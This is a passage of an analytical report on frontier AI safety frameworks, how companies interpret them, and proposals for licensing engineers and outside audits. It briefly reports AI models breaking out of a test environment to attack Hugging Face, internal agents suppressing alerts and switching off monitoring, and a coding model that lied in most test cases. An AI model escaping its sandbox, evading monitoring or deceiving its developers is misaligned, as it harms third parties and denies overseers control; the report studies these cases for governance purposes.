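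OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. A few days of silence after an unprecedented incident are understandable, but nobody outside the company could decide the question in the meantime.

By August 19, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards. This costly pause is evidence that companies sometimes stop work for safety, but it was narrower than a halt to development and came after OpenAI's models had attacked another firm. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework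 before any of its models reached Critical.

The attorney general who had declined to comment in February sued OpenAI on November 16. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming the attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The suit relies on state laws on public nuisance and on unfair or fraudulent business practices, and alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general also pointed to OpenAI's admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and that since July it had published detailed reports and strengthened its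 safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, and a judge could decide the case without ruling on what the framework's table means.

### A material increase and a limit on lying

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

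The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch. A week after the upgrade, the company brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that people had used a leading model for seven days before Google announced it.

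Google's first answer would be weak even if Deep Think had run on the old model, because the clause is about an increase in performance. A company can produce one without training anything new, for instance by letting a model reason for longer. A score 2.7 times as high is hard to call immaterial in the ordinary sense of the word.

Google had a better defence that it does not seem to have used. It could have argued, like the narrow reader of the invented testing clause, that "material" means material to the danger, and that puzzles about abstract patterns reveal little about weapons or hacking. Google's second answer also raises the possibility that it evaluated the upgrade but published nothing. The quoted clause requires an evaluation but doesn't mention publishing it, so Google may have complied.

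The evidence here is weaker than in OpenAI's case. It comes from a critic of Google, and the claim about the underlying model rests on the timing of two releases. The episode shows that Google's disclosure was poor and that the word "material" is vague enough to dispute. It isn't good evidence that Google interpreted the word out of self-interest, because the company never explained how it understood it.

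xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had a much clearer norm. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and then a fuller one in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version set a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. If a model lied more than 50% of the time, xAI would not deploy it. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

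xAI's explanation, according to Gallagher, was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. One can see why a company might want such an exception, since a programmer mostly needs code that runs. Gallagher replies that a coding model often acts on its own, with access to files and tools, so the danger of losing control of it is if anything greater.

The limit as she reports it has no exception for coding models, and xAI had published it only a week earlier. The company must have known by then that a coding model was on the way, and it could have written in an exception. The drafters may have had only chat models in mind. But a limit that xAI sets aside the first time a product exceeds it hasn't constrained the company. Gallagher counts this as ignoring the rule, which fits better than calling it a narrow reading, because xAI didn't point to any wording that would make "a model"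 exclude coding models.

Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49%. That could mean the rule worked and xAI trained the model until it was honest enough to release. It could also mean someone picked the most favourable of several results. If the test had 1,000 questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% and 51% would be practically the same result. A numerical limit leaves little room to dispute the wording, but the company still decides how many times to run the test and which score to report.

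### Pressure to find nothing

The evidence about motive so far has come from outside, but Holden Karnofsky, the adviser who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has given an inside account. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow development on its own if it declared that a model had crossed the next weapons threshold or the higher threshold for automating AI research. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little visible benefit to the public.

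In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes of feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he wished it weren't in that position.

Gallagher treats Karnofsky's account as confirmation of the Midas Project's argument. The account is good evidence that the pressure existed, because companies rarely gain from admitting such a thing, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure had no effect. Karnofsky was assessing decisions that he and his colleagues had worked on, and experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing their own bias. He also wanted to replace the old policy, partly because of the pressure, so even the admission helped his side of an internal debate.

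Suppose a company considers only its own costs when deciding whether to declare that it has crossed a threshold. Declaring would cost it $800 million in delayed products, while failing to declare a real crossing would eventually cost it $1 billion in lost trust. It would declare only if it thought the chance of a crossing was above 80%. If declaring cost just $100 million, it would declare at anything above 10%. The more expensive the duties that follow a finding, the more evidence such a company would want before making it.

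In February 2026, Anthropic tried to address this problem by reducing what a finding of high risk would require it to do. Its Risk Reports now describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to be honest in them when their answer can't force the company to stop. GovAI notes that the policy gives the same justification, saying that burdensome consequences had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that higher thresholds had been reached. The drawback is that a finding that doesn't require Anthropic to act protects people only if someone else acts on it.

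Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses critics' argument that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, voluntary self-governance has failed, though gracefully, since Anthropic noticed. On this view, Anthropic could have kept the pause requirement and let someone else do the measuring. It would then have had less influence over the finding and would have had to accept a pause on an outsider's word.

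Publishing the reasons for a decision provides some protection. When Anthropic first activated its stronger safeguards, it published a report explaining why they were good enough. Karnofsky recalls that since then, when staff wanted to loosen a filter, colleagues have often told them they would have to explain the change in the next update. That makes a lenient decision more awkward, though the people who make it still decide what the explanation includes.

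### Changing the text

Anthropic has openly changed its policy several times when it had trouble meeting a requirement. It lengthened the interval between tests after its 2024 self-review found that one round was late. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause.

The change to the testing interval is the weakest evidence of self-interest. The delay was only three days, and a company trying to deceive people could have left the delay out of its review.

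The insider amendment is more doubtful. Staff had read the original wording in two ways, and Anthropic chose between them when it amended the rule. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that the company probably already met the looser one without the limits on outgoing data it had worked hard to build. The unclear wording was a reason to amend the rule, but if Anthropic had done so a year before it needed to comply, outsiders would have had less reason to suspect that the deadline influenced its choice.

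Dropping the pause commitment was a much larger change. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against government-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve without nearly coming to a halt. He had pushed for the change for about a year.

Anthropic's main argument, as GovAI summarises it, is that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops, a less careful one may take the lead, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Hermle and Leicht's prediction fits the outcome, but the argument isn't simply an excuse, because a pause by one company could increase the danger if its rivals used the time to overtake it. However, every company in a race can make the same argument, including the careless ones,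 and each will tend to think of itself as the responsible one.

Karnofsky denies that the policy was ever meant as an unconditional promise. METR's original proposal for such policies, which he helped develop in 2023, included an escape clause that let a developer continue its work if others' progress was dangerous enough and it had exhausted the alternatives. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revision if competitors did not make similar commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he accepts that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

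Under the new policy, if Anthropic proceeds with a high-risk system, it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. It must also compare its safeguards with what it knows of its competitors' and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. This is a real duty to disclose, but it is milder than what METR proposed, because Anthropic can meet it without announcing that its work has become unsafe.

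Karnofsky preferred to make the change early because he thought abandoning the commitment at the last moment would encourage other companies to behave worse. The timing makes the change more honest in one respect. Anthropic said in advance that it would not promise to stop, rather than waiting until it had a dangerous model and then finding an ambiguity in the text. But it acted before the promise had required it to stop, so nobody found out whether it would have kept its word.

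A rewritten norm is also hard to enforce. As Johnston described SB 53 to Nolan, a company can adopt whatever safety plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Anthropic had in any case written a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy that law. In its note on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI applied its preferred reading of the text at once and promised to write that reading into later versions. Once it does, future readers will find the meaning OpenAI claimed for the old clause stated plainly in the new one.

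### Decisions that went against the company

The critics' list of cases is also biased, because watchdogs search for lenient decisions and strict ones rarely make the news. Suppose honest interpreters resolved doubtful clauses in the company's favour half the time. The chance of four in a row going that way is 1 in 16, or about 6%, so four lenient decisions might look suspicious. But if companies had resolved 40 doubtful clauses that year, half in their own favour, a watchdog would have had 20 examples to choose from. Measuring the tendency would require a complete list of the decisions, including those that went against the company, and no developer publishes one.

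Some of the decisions in which companies chose the less convenient reading of their own rules are public. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards although its evidence on the weapons risk was inconclusive. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High on similar grounds. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours attacking the model's filters, and customers who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. The filters also inconvenienced users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37% of the user requests that OpenAI's monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories. A company that always chose the convenient interpretation would have concluded that the model fell just short of High.

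In these cases the companies accepted an uncertain finding against themselves when the safeguards were expensive but achievable. They had spent months building the filters and could keep selling the models. They interpreted the duty narrowly or changed it when they had no adequate safeguard ready, as with OpenAI's internal monitoring, or when they saw no way to build one without stopping, as with Anthropic's defence against government hackers. Hermle and Leicht's word "easily" is too strong, since Anthropic argued internally for about a year before it gave up the pause. Karnofsky's forecast is nonetheless close to theirs. He does not believe that any leading AI company will pause or significantly slow down on its own because a policy of this kind requires it.

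## The case for making AI development a licensed profession

Engineers might be able to stop an unsafe release when their company won't. Today, an engineer can refuse to work on a release they think is unsafe, but the company can usually give the job to a colleague. Supporters of licensing want every engineer who might take that job to answer to the same outside body, as doctors and lawyers do.

Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most detailed case for licensing AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. She traces harmful AI to engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her opening example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19 in 2020, when some developers built, tested and deployed a system within four weeks. One review of 731 systems found only five that predicted patients' outcomes adequately in studies at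 low risk of bias. Another review examined 62 systems and found none fit for clinical use. Sharma argues that if engineers needed a licence, basic errors in such a tool would be malpractice. A witness has since cited her proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

The errors in the Covid tools were largely failures of competence, which training and an exam can reduce. In the disputes over OpenAI's and Google's safety rules, the critics did not accuse the staff of lacking skill, so an exam would probably have changed little. In such cases, the argument for a licence depends on the duty it imposes and the discipline for breaching it.

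### What a profession adds to a company code

Members of a profession share a body of knowledge and must pass an exam in it before practising. A surgeon who changes hospitals still follows the same standards of surgery, whereas an engineer who moves from Microsoft to Anthropic has to learn a new staff code. Professionals also owe a duty to the public, or to a patient or client, that outranks their duty to an employer. A company can write a similar duty into its code, but can also remove it. A professional body can bar a member from practising anywhere, while an employer can normally do no more than dismiss someone, who may start work at a competitor the next month.

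A licensing body that can end an engineer's career gives her more to lose by acting dishonestly. Suppose a manager asks her to sign a safety report that she believes is misleading. Refusing would cost her $100,000 in lost pay while she looks for another job. If she signs, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out. Without licensing, being found out would also cost her $100,000, so signing has an expected cost of $5,000. With licensing, she would lose a career worth $5 million, so signing has an expected cost of $250,000 and refusing is cheaper. But if the licensing body were so slow or understaffed that her chance of losing the licence fell below 2%, signing would again be cheaper than refusing.

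A licence would also change an engineer's position in court. American judges have refused to hold computing workers to a professional standard of care, partly because the work requires no licence. Sharma wants to make malpractice claims possible. If standards required engineers to document their decisions, as doctors keep notes of consultations, an injured person could find out where development went wrong, and insurance would help pay the damages. An engineer could cite the profession's accepted practice in her defence if she had followed it, which would give her a reason to insist on that practice when a manager wanted a short cut.

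Sharma proposes that the federal government create a licensing board that includes members of the public. The board would decide which jobs need a licence. She thinks training a model certainly should, but leaves the board to decide about compiling data and testing. The board would also enforce technical and ethical standards, with penalties ranging from extra training and fines to loss of the licence. She would model the standards on the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years on, reviewing research, testing draft criteria in the field and taking public comments.

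She would exempt academic research and open-source work, since a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. That distinction would be awkward to apply at a frontier developer. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment, and one of them was still unreleased. A licence for people who build products for the public might not have covered the engineers who ran that test.

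### How far AI development still differs from medicine

Medicine took a long time to build the institutions that make its principles effective. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles, and reviewers had noticed how closely these resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance gave the AI principles more credit than they deserved.

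Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of protecting the patient's health, and the law requires doctors to pursue it. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. An insurer may buy a model to assess its customers, and a model that serves the insurer may harm those customers. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders. That is a little less true now, because Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. But his argument still holds here, because only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and it doesn't protect an engineer who puts the public first.

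Medicine also has a long professional history, and disasters shaped much of it. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt saw no comparable moments in AI, whose developers come from many disciplines with different traditions. The attack on Hugging Face could turn out to be such a moment. The elements that METR found in the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies are also the beginnings of shared norms, but they apply to companies and offer little guidance on what an individual engineer should refuse to do.

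Mittelstadt's claim that AI lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice is now the most dated part of his argument. People can sincerely disagree about what fairness requires, so every step from the principle to a technical specification needs its own justification. Microsoft's teams now start from numbered requirements, and developers have used capability thresholds to turn a general fear of biological weapons into specific tests and safeguards. But Mittelstadt wanted methods that had been shown to work in practice, and so far companies have mostly shown that they can write detailed requirements.

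Negligent doctors can be sued and lose their licence. When Mittelstadt wrote, AI developers faced little risk of similar penalties, and a company could sign up to a vague code without consequence. California can now take a large developer to court for breaking its own safety framework, but individual engineers still face little risk of being penalised.

Mittelstadt called it a "regulatory oddity" that societies license people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment. He suggested starting with the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he also warned that talk of professional ethics is convenient for companies, because it directs attention to unethical individuals and away from the organisations that constrain them. This objection applies to Sharma's plan. She expects licensed engineers to resist their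 employers, but an employer could also use a licensed engineer as a scapegoat.

### Codes and certificates without a licence

Computing already has codes that put the public first. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing researchers and professionals, makes the public good "always the primary consideration" (ACM, 2018). Members must report signs of a risk that might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may need to blow the whistle, after weighing the facts carefully. Members may disclose confidential information to the appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a violation of the law or the code. The code also calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning, and for frequent reassessment of any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict.

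Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reports that the code urges developers not to market some products at all if they can't reduce the ill effects. The IEEE, the electrical and electronics engineers' society, asks its members to hold the public's safety, health and welfare "paramount". ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* says engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe. An engineer who followed that clause would have needed such a belief about GPT-5.3-Codex, however anyone interpreted the table in OpenAI's framework. A broad professional duty is harder to escape through a narrow reading than a company's detailed rule, though people can still disagree about what "safe" means.

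ACM can enforce its code only against its own members. Under the procedure in force in 2022, a member of the public or a colleague normally had to complain within 180 days. The chair of the ethics committee could decline a case, for instance because another institution had a greater interest in it. If the accused member contested the finding, the case could go to ACM's governing council, where three quarters of all council members had to agree on a penalty. ACM kept the proceedings as confidential as it could. The heaviest penalty was expulsion, and an expelled AI engineer could still keep working as one.

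ACM considers few cases. In *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine, a committee reported only five to ten complaints a year under the code, of which two to five were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 complaints a year under its publication policies, on matters such as plagiarism. Mittelstadt cites an experiment in which the code had little effect on engineers' decisions, and with so few cases they had little reason to fear it. ACM has since revised the procedure. According to ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for 2023–24, the committee was also exploring how to apply the code to non-members and to AI. As far as the committee knew, only four of its 21 members came from industry.

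Private associations offer exams for people who want a personal credential in AI. The IAPP, which began as an association of privacy professionals, has one in AI governance, covering how AI works, which laws apply to it, and how an organisation should oversee its development and use. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information systems, offers certificates in auditing AI and in managing its security to candidates who already hold a qualification in those fields. These exams mainly suit lawyers, privacy and compliance staff, auditors and security managers. They certify a person's knowledge, unlike the certificates that auditors issue to whole companies. But nobody needs these personal credentials to train a model, so someone who loses theirs can keep working.

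### The industrial exemption and the failed exam

The United States licenses engineers, but many in industry don't need a licence. A typical exemption covers engineers whom a manufacturer employs to work on its own products. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) reports in *Professional Licensing Exemptions* that exemptions exist to varying degrees in 53 states and territories. It also reports a view that industry agreed to the original licensing laws, which covered every state and territory by 1950, in return for these exemptions. AI companies would have the same reason to ask for an exemption. If they got it, the licence would apply to independent consultants but not to the engineers who build the most powerful models.

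Engineers disagree about the exemption. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) called for states to abolish it. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the exemption and would not reconsider until licensing boards made it easier for engineers to practise in more than one state. Sharma's federal licence would avoid that problem. A disaster can also weaken an exemption. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the federal government required a licensed engineer to review and certify certain changes to the cement and casing of offshore wells.

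Software engineers mostly ignored a chance to get licences. Ten state licensing boards supported a national exam (C+S Engineer, *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*), and its developers included NSPE and two IEEE bodies (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). The exam council, NCEES, first held it in 2013. Five sittings attracted 81 candidates in total, and only 19 registered for April 2018. The council's rules call for a review when an exam has fewer than 50 new candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it withdrew this one after April 2019.

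The low numbers are good evidence that software engineers saw little value in an optional licence. They are weaker evidence about a compulsory one, because few people will sit an exam their job doesn't require. Anyone who wants to license AI engineers would have to make the licence compulsory from the start, and would then face the companies' full opposition.

### The advocates' replies

One objection is that AI development has too few agreed standards for a board to enforce. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) favours strict liability for now, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts could later adopt a malpractice standard for work that depends on expert judgment. Sharma replies that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would push engineers to agree on some. She points out that no profession has complete standards,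 and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work.

Her reply is convincing about gaps in the standards, but less convincing about speed. If experts had begun a manual in 2020 on the psychiatrists' six-year schedule, it would have taken shape before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reached its ninth version in under three years. A board could cope by setting minimum requirements, such as documenting safety tests and never misreporting them, and leaving the methods to shorter guidance that it could change quickly.

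Critics of licensing also argue that professions use it to keep out competitors. Nearly a third of American workers need a licence, and cosmetologists have to train for ten times as many days on average as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences are hard to justify, but thinks licensing is worthwhile where customers can't judge the quality of the work. To guard against protectionism, she suggests that the licensing board include lay members with an interest in enforcing the standards, and as many non-practising AI engineers as practising ones. She also wants the government to fund the board well, and thinks a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. American courts can also apply competition law to licensing boards that the state doesn't actively supervise.

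Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, wasn't sure the idea was feasible yet. One difficulty is that a company can move work to a country that doesn't require a licence. Developers are also trying to automate AI research, and an AI system has no livelihood to lose if its licence is revoked.

NSPE has a narrower proposal that would address some of these difficulties. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued for holding people who build or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to the standards of licensed engineers. NSPE has also asked for AI projects to include a licensed or certified person who can approve or reject them, and for third-party checks under a licensed engineer. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work from these requirements. Even so, a law could require a licence for one decision, as the offshore drilling rule does, without licensing everyone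 who writes code. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already approves decisions to release models. If that post required a licence, the officer would risk losing it by approving a bad release.

### Medicine and law

Members of the professions that Sharma wants to copy have often been reluctant to discipline one another. She reports that American medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors, and that the public often sees professional discipline as too slow, secret and soft.

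British medicine had a much graver failure. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry concluded in 2004 that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, had put too much weight on doctors' interests and too little on protecting patients. Doctors used to elect many of the council's members. They no longer do, and since 2009 half its members have been lay people. Its disciplinary panels can now find against a doctor on the balance of probabilities, where they once needed proof beyond reasonable doubt.

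Doctors also have to renew their licences. Under revalidation, which began in December 2012, a doctor has regular appraisals, and a "responsible officer" recommends to the council, normally every five years, whether the licence should continue. This suits AI better than a single entry exam, since an engineer's knowledge goes out of date quickly. But the officer is usually a senior doctor in the same organisation, so the outside regulator depends on insiders for much of its evidence. Revalidation would probably not have caught Shipman, who falsified records and was popular with his patients. Introducing it also took almost thirteen years after his conviction.

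The Law Society in England used to both regulate solicitors and represent their interests. In 2004, a government review by Sir David Clementi recommended that the legal professions separate the two jobs. The Legal Services Act 2007 put a Legal Services Board with a lay majority above the professions' own regulators, and moved customers' complaints about poor service to an ombudsman. Lawyers kept their licences and specialist standards but lost the final say over their own regulation.

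The Act also allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms, and it addressed the pressure these owners might put on their lawyers, which licensed AI engineers would also face from executives. Owners and managers of such a firm must not cause its lawyers to breach their professional duties, and the firm must have a head of legal practice, who must report breaches of its licence to the regulator. Under a similar law for AI, a company would breach its own licence if an executive pressed an engineer to sign a misleading safety report. The law would require licensing companies as well as engineers, which partly answers Mittelstadt's objection.

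### The Dutch bankers' oath

An oath is the easiest part of a profession to copy. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" and compares it to the pledge that new doctors take. The Netherlands has a similar oath for banking, an occupation with no common training or entry exam. Since April 2015, bank employees there have had to swear or promise to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, staff and society, and to put the customer's interests at the centre.

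The Dutch system has more force than a ceremony because it includes disciplinary rules. People can report a banker to a foundation that the industry set up, and its disciplinary body can reprimand, fine or temporarily ban the banker from working in the sector. In effect, the banks created a penalty that applies across employers without first creating a profession. A few large AI developers could do the same by agreeing not to employ anyone under a ban.

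The disciplinary cases have included employees who looked at the accounts of relatives or former partners without a business reason, and others who forged signatures. In cases like these, one person committed a clear breach. It would be much harder to discipline someone for a decision that passed through several committees, such as releasing a model based on a doubtful reading of a safety framework.

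The number of cases also isn't a measure of whether the oath made bankers behave better, since more cases might mean worse conduct or a greater willingness to report it. The oath reached the whole industry at about the same time, so there was no similar group of Dutch bankers without it for comparison. Regulators were also tightening other rules after the financial crisis, which could also have affected conduct.

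The bankers also swear to keep confidential what their employers entrust to them. Most bank secrets are harmless to the public, but an AI engineer might need to reveal an employer's secret to warn people of a danger. If developers copied the Dutch oath without an exception like ACM's for evidence of wrongdoing, they could use the threat of an industry-wide ban to keep that engineer quiet.

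## The case for outside rules and outside auditors

A licensed engineer can truthfully sign a statement that her company followed its safety framework even if the framework requires almost nothing. People who want outside rules therefore start with the company rather than the engineer. They want outsiders to write the minimum standard and to certify that the company has met it.

Outside rules and outside audits are each weak without the other. A company that writes its own framework can pass an outside audit by promising little. Even under outside rules, a company that judges its own compliance can decide doubtful cases in its own favour, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

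### Accounting boards and licensed regulators

Gallagher takes her model from company accounting. In the United States, a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards, and a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. A company prepares its accounts under those standards, and an outside firm audits the accounts.

A similar board for AI could decide which dangers every developer must test for, how hard testers must try to get a dangerous answer out of a model, and what a company should do when the results are inconclusive. It could also define a "material" gain in performance before any company's launch depended on the definition. Gallagher thinks Dean Ball is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards for AI, but she doesn't accept that the companies should write them instead. A board of specialists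 could know the subject nearly as well as the companies do and change a clause without waiting for a legislature.

The comparison with accounting is weaker on measurement. Accountants argue about how to value an asset but all count in dollars, while AI developers have no common unit for danger. Anthropic's quick biology tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. If a board made every developer run the same poor test, the results would be comparable but mean very little. The board would probably have to start with rules about evidence and disclosure, and leave most pass marks until the science improved. It would also need auditors willing to displease the companies that pay them, and audit firms have a mixed record on that.

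Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a limit on how often a model helps with a weapon. Private regulators, licensed and overseen by the government, would compete to develop technical methods of achieving it, and each developer would have to hire one. A regulator that found a cheaper way to reach the outcome would win clients, but it could lose its licence if its clients missed the outcome.

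Competition gives private regulators a reason to keep their methods up to date, but it also gives them a reason to be lenient, because developers choose whom to hire. The government has to catch the lenient ones, which is hard when the disasters it wants to prevent are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% per developer per year, while a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. If each has five clients for five years, the strict regulator has a 98% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the lenient one still has a 78% chance. A government that waited for disasters usually couldn't tell the two apart. It would have to measure something more frequent, such as how often hired attackers get past a model's filters, and that would require much of the technical skill it had hoped to leave to the private regulators.

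Anthropic itself says in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests that, in the meantime, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this by voluntary agreement.

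The current policy also contains promises that are hard to apply without outsiders. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures and it can't yet match them. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. An auditor with access to every leading developer could supply some of that information, and would make it harder for each company to assume that its rivals are careless.

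### State laws that make a company keep its word

California's SB 53 has made developers' own frameworks legally binding since January 2026. It applies in full to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models the company uses internally. If the company breaks its own framework, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

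The law lets the company decide what goes in its framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can set its capability thresholds as high as it likes. It can also change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

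An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

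A million dollars is a small sum for these companies. It is about 18 hours' revenue at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 26 minutes' at $20 billion a year, roughly the rate Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026. A company that expected to lose $50 million by delaying a release would save money by breaking its framework unless it expected to be fined for at least 50 violations, and SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. The penalty probably matters more as a public finding that the company broke its word. A developer that breaks its framework could also face claims under other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place.

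New York's version takes effect in January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles much the same ten subjects. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million.

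New York's more important difference from California may be its regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. An office inside the department will carry out the act, and the large developers will split its costs. If the department uses that authority to define "in detail," someone outside the companies will have written part of the minimum standard. Otherwise, New York's framework duty will be close to California's.

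Illinois has added the audit requirement that California dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and that the law goes beyond California's and New York's by requiring an annual independent audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted their competitors to face the same checks, or expected an audit against their own frameworks to be easy to pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties begin in January 2027 and the audits a year later.

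| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own framework from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

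Even where legislators write the rule, the company is usually the first to interpret it. All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it narrowly. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, it would probably count only under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception. A company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of the clause, but the attorney general can take the dispute to a judge, unlike a dispute over a staff code.

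Federal law could also displace the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for a safety framework or an independent check. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires audits that are at least as strict as the state's or substantially equivalent to them.

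### The European Union's code

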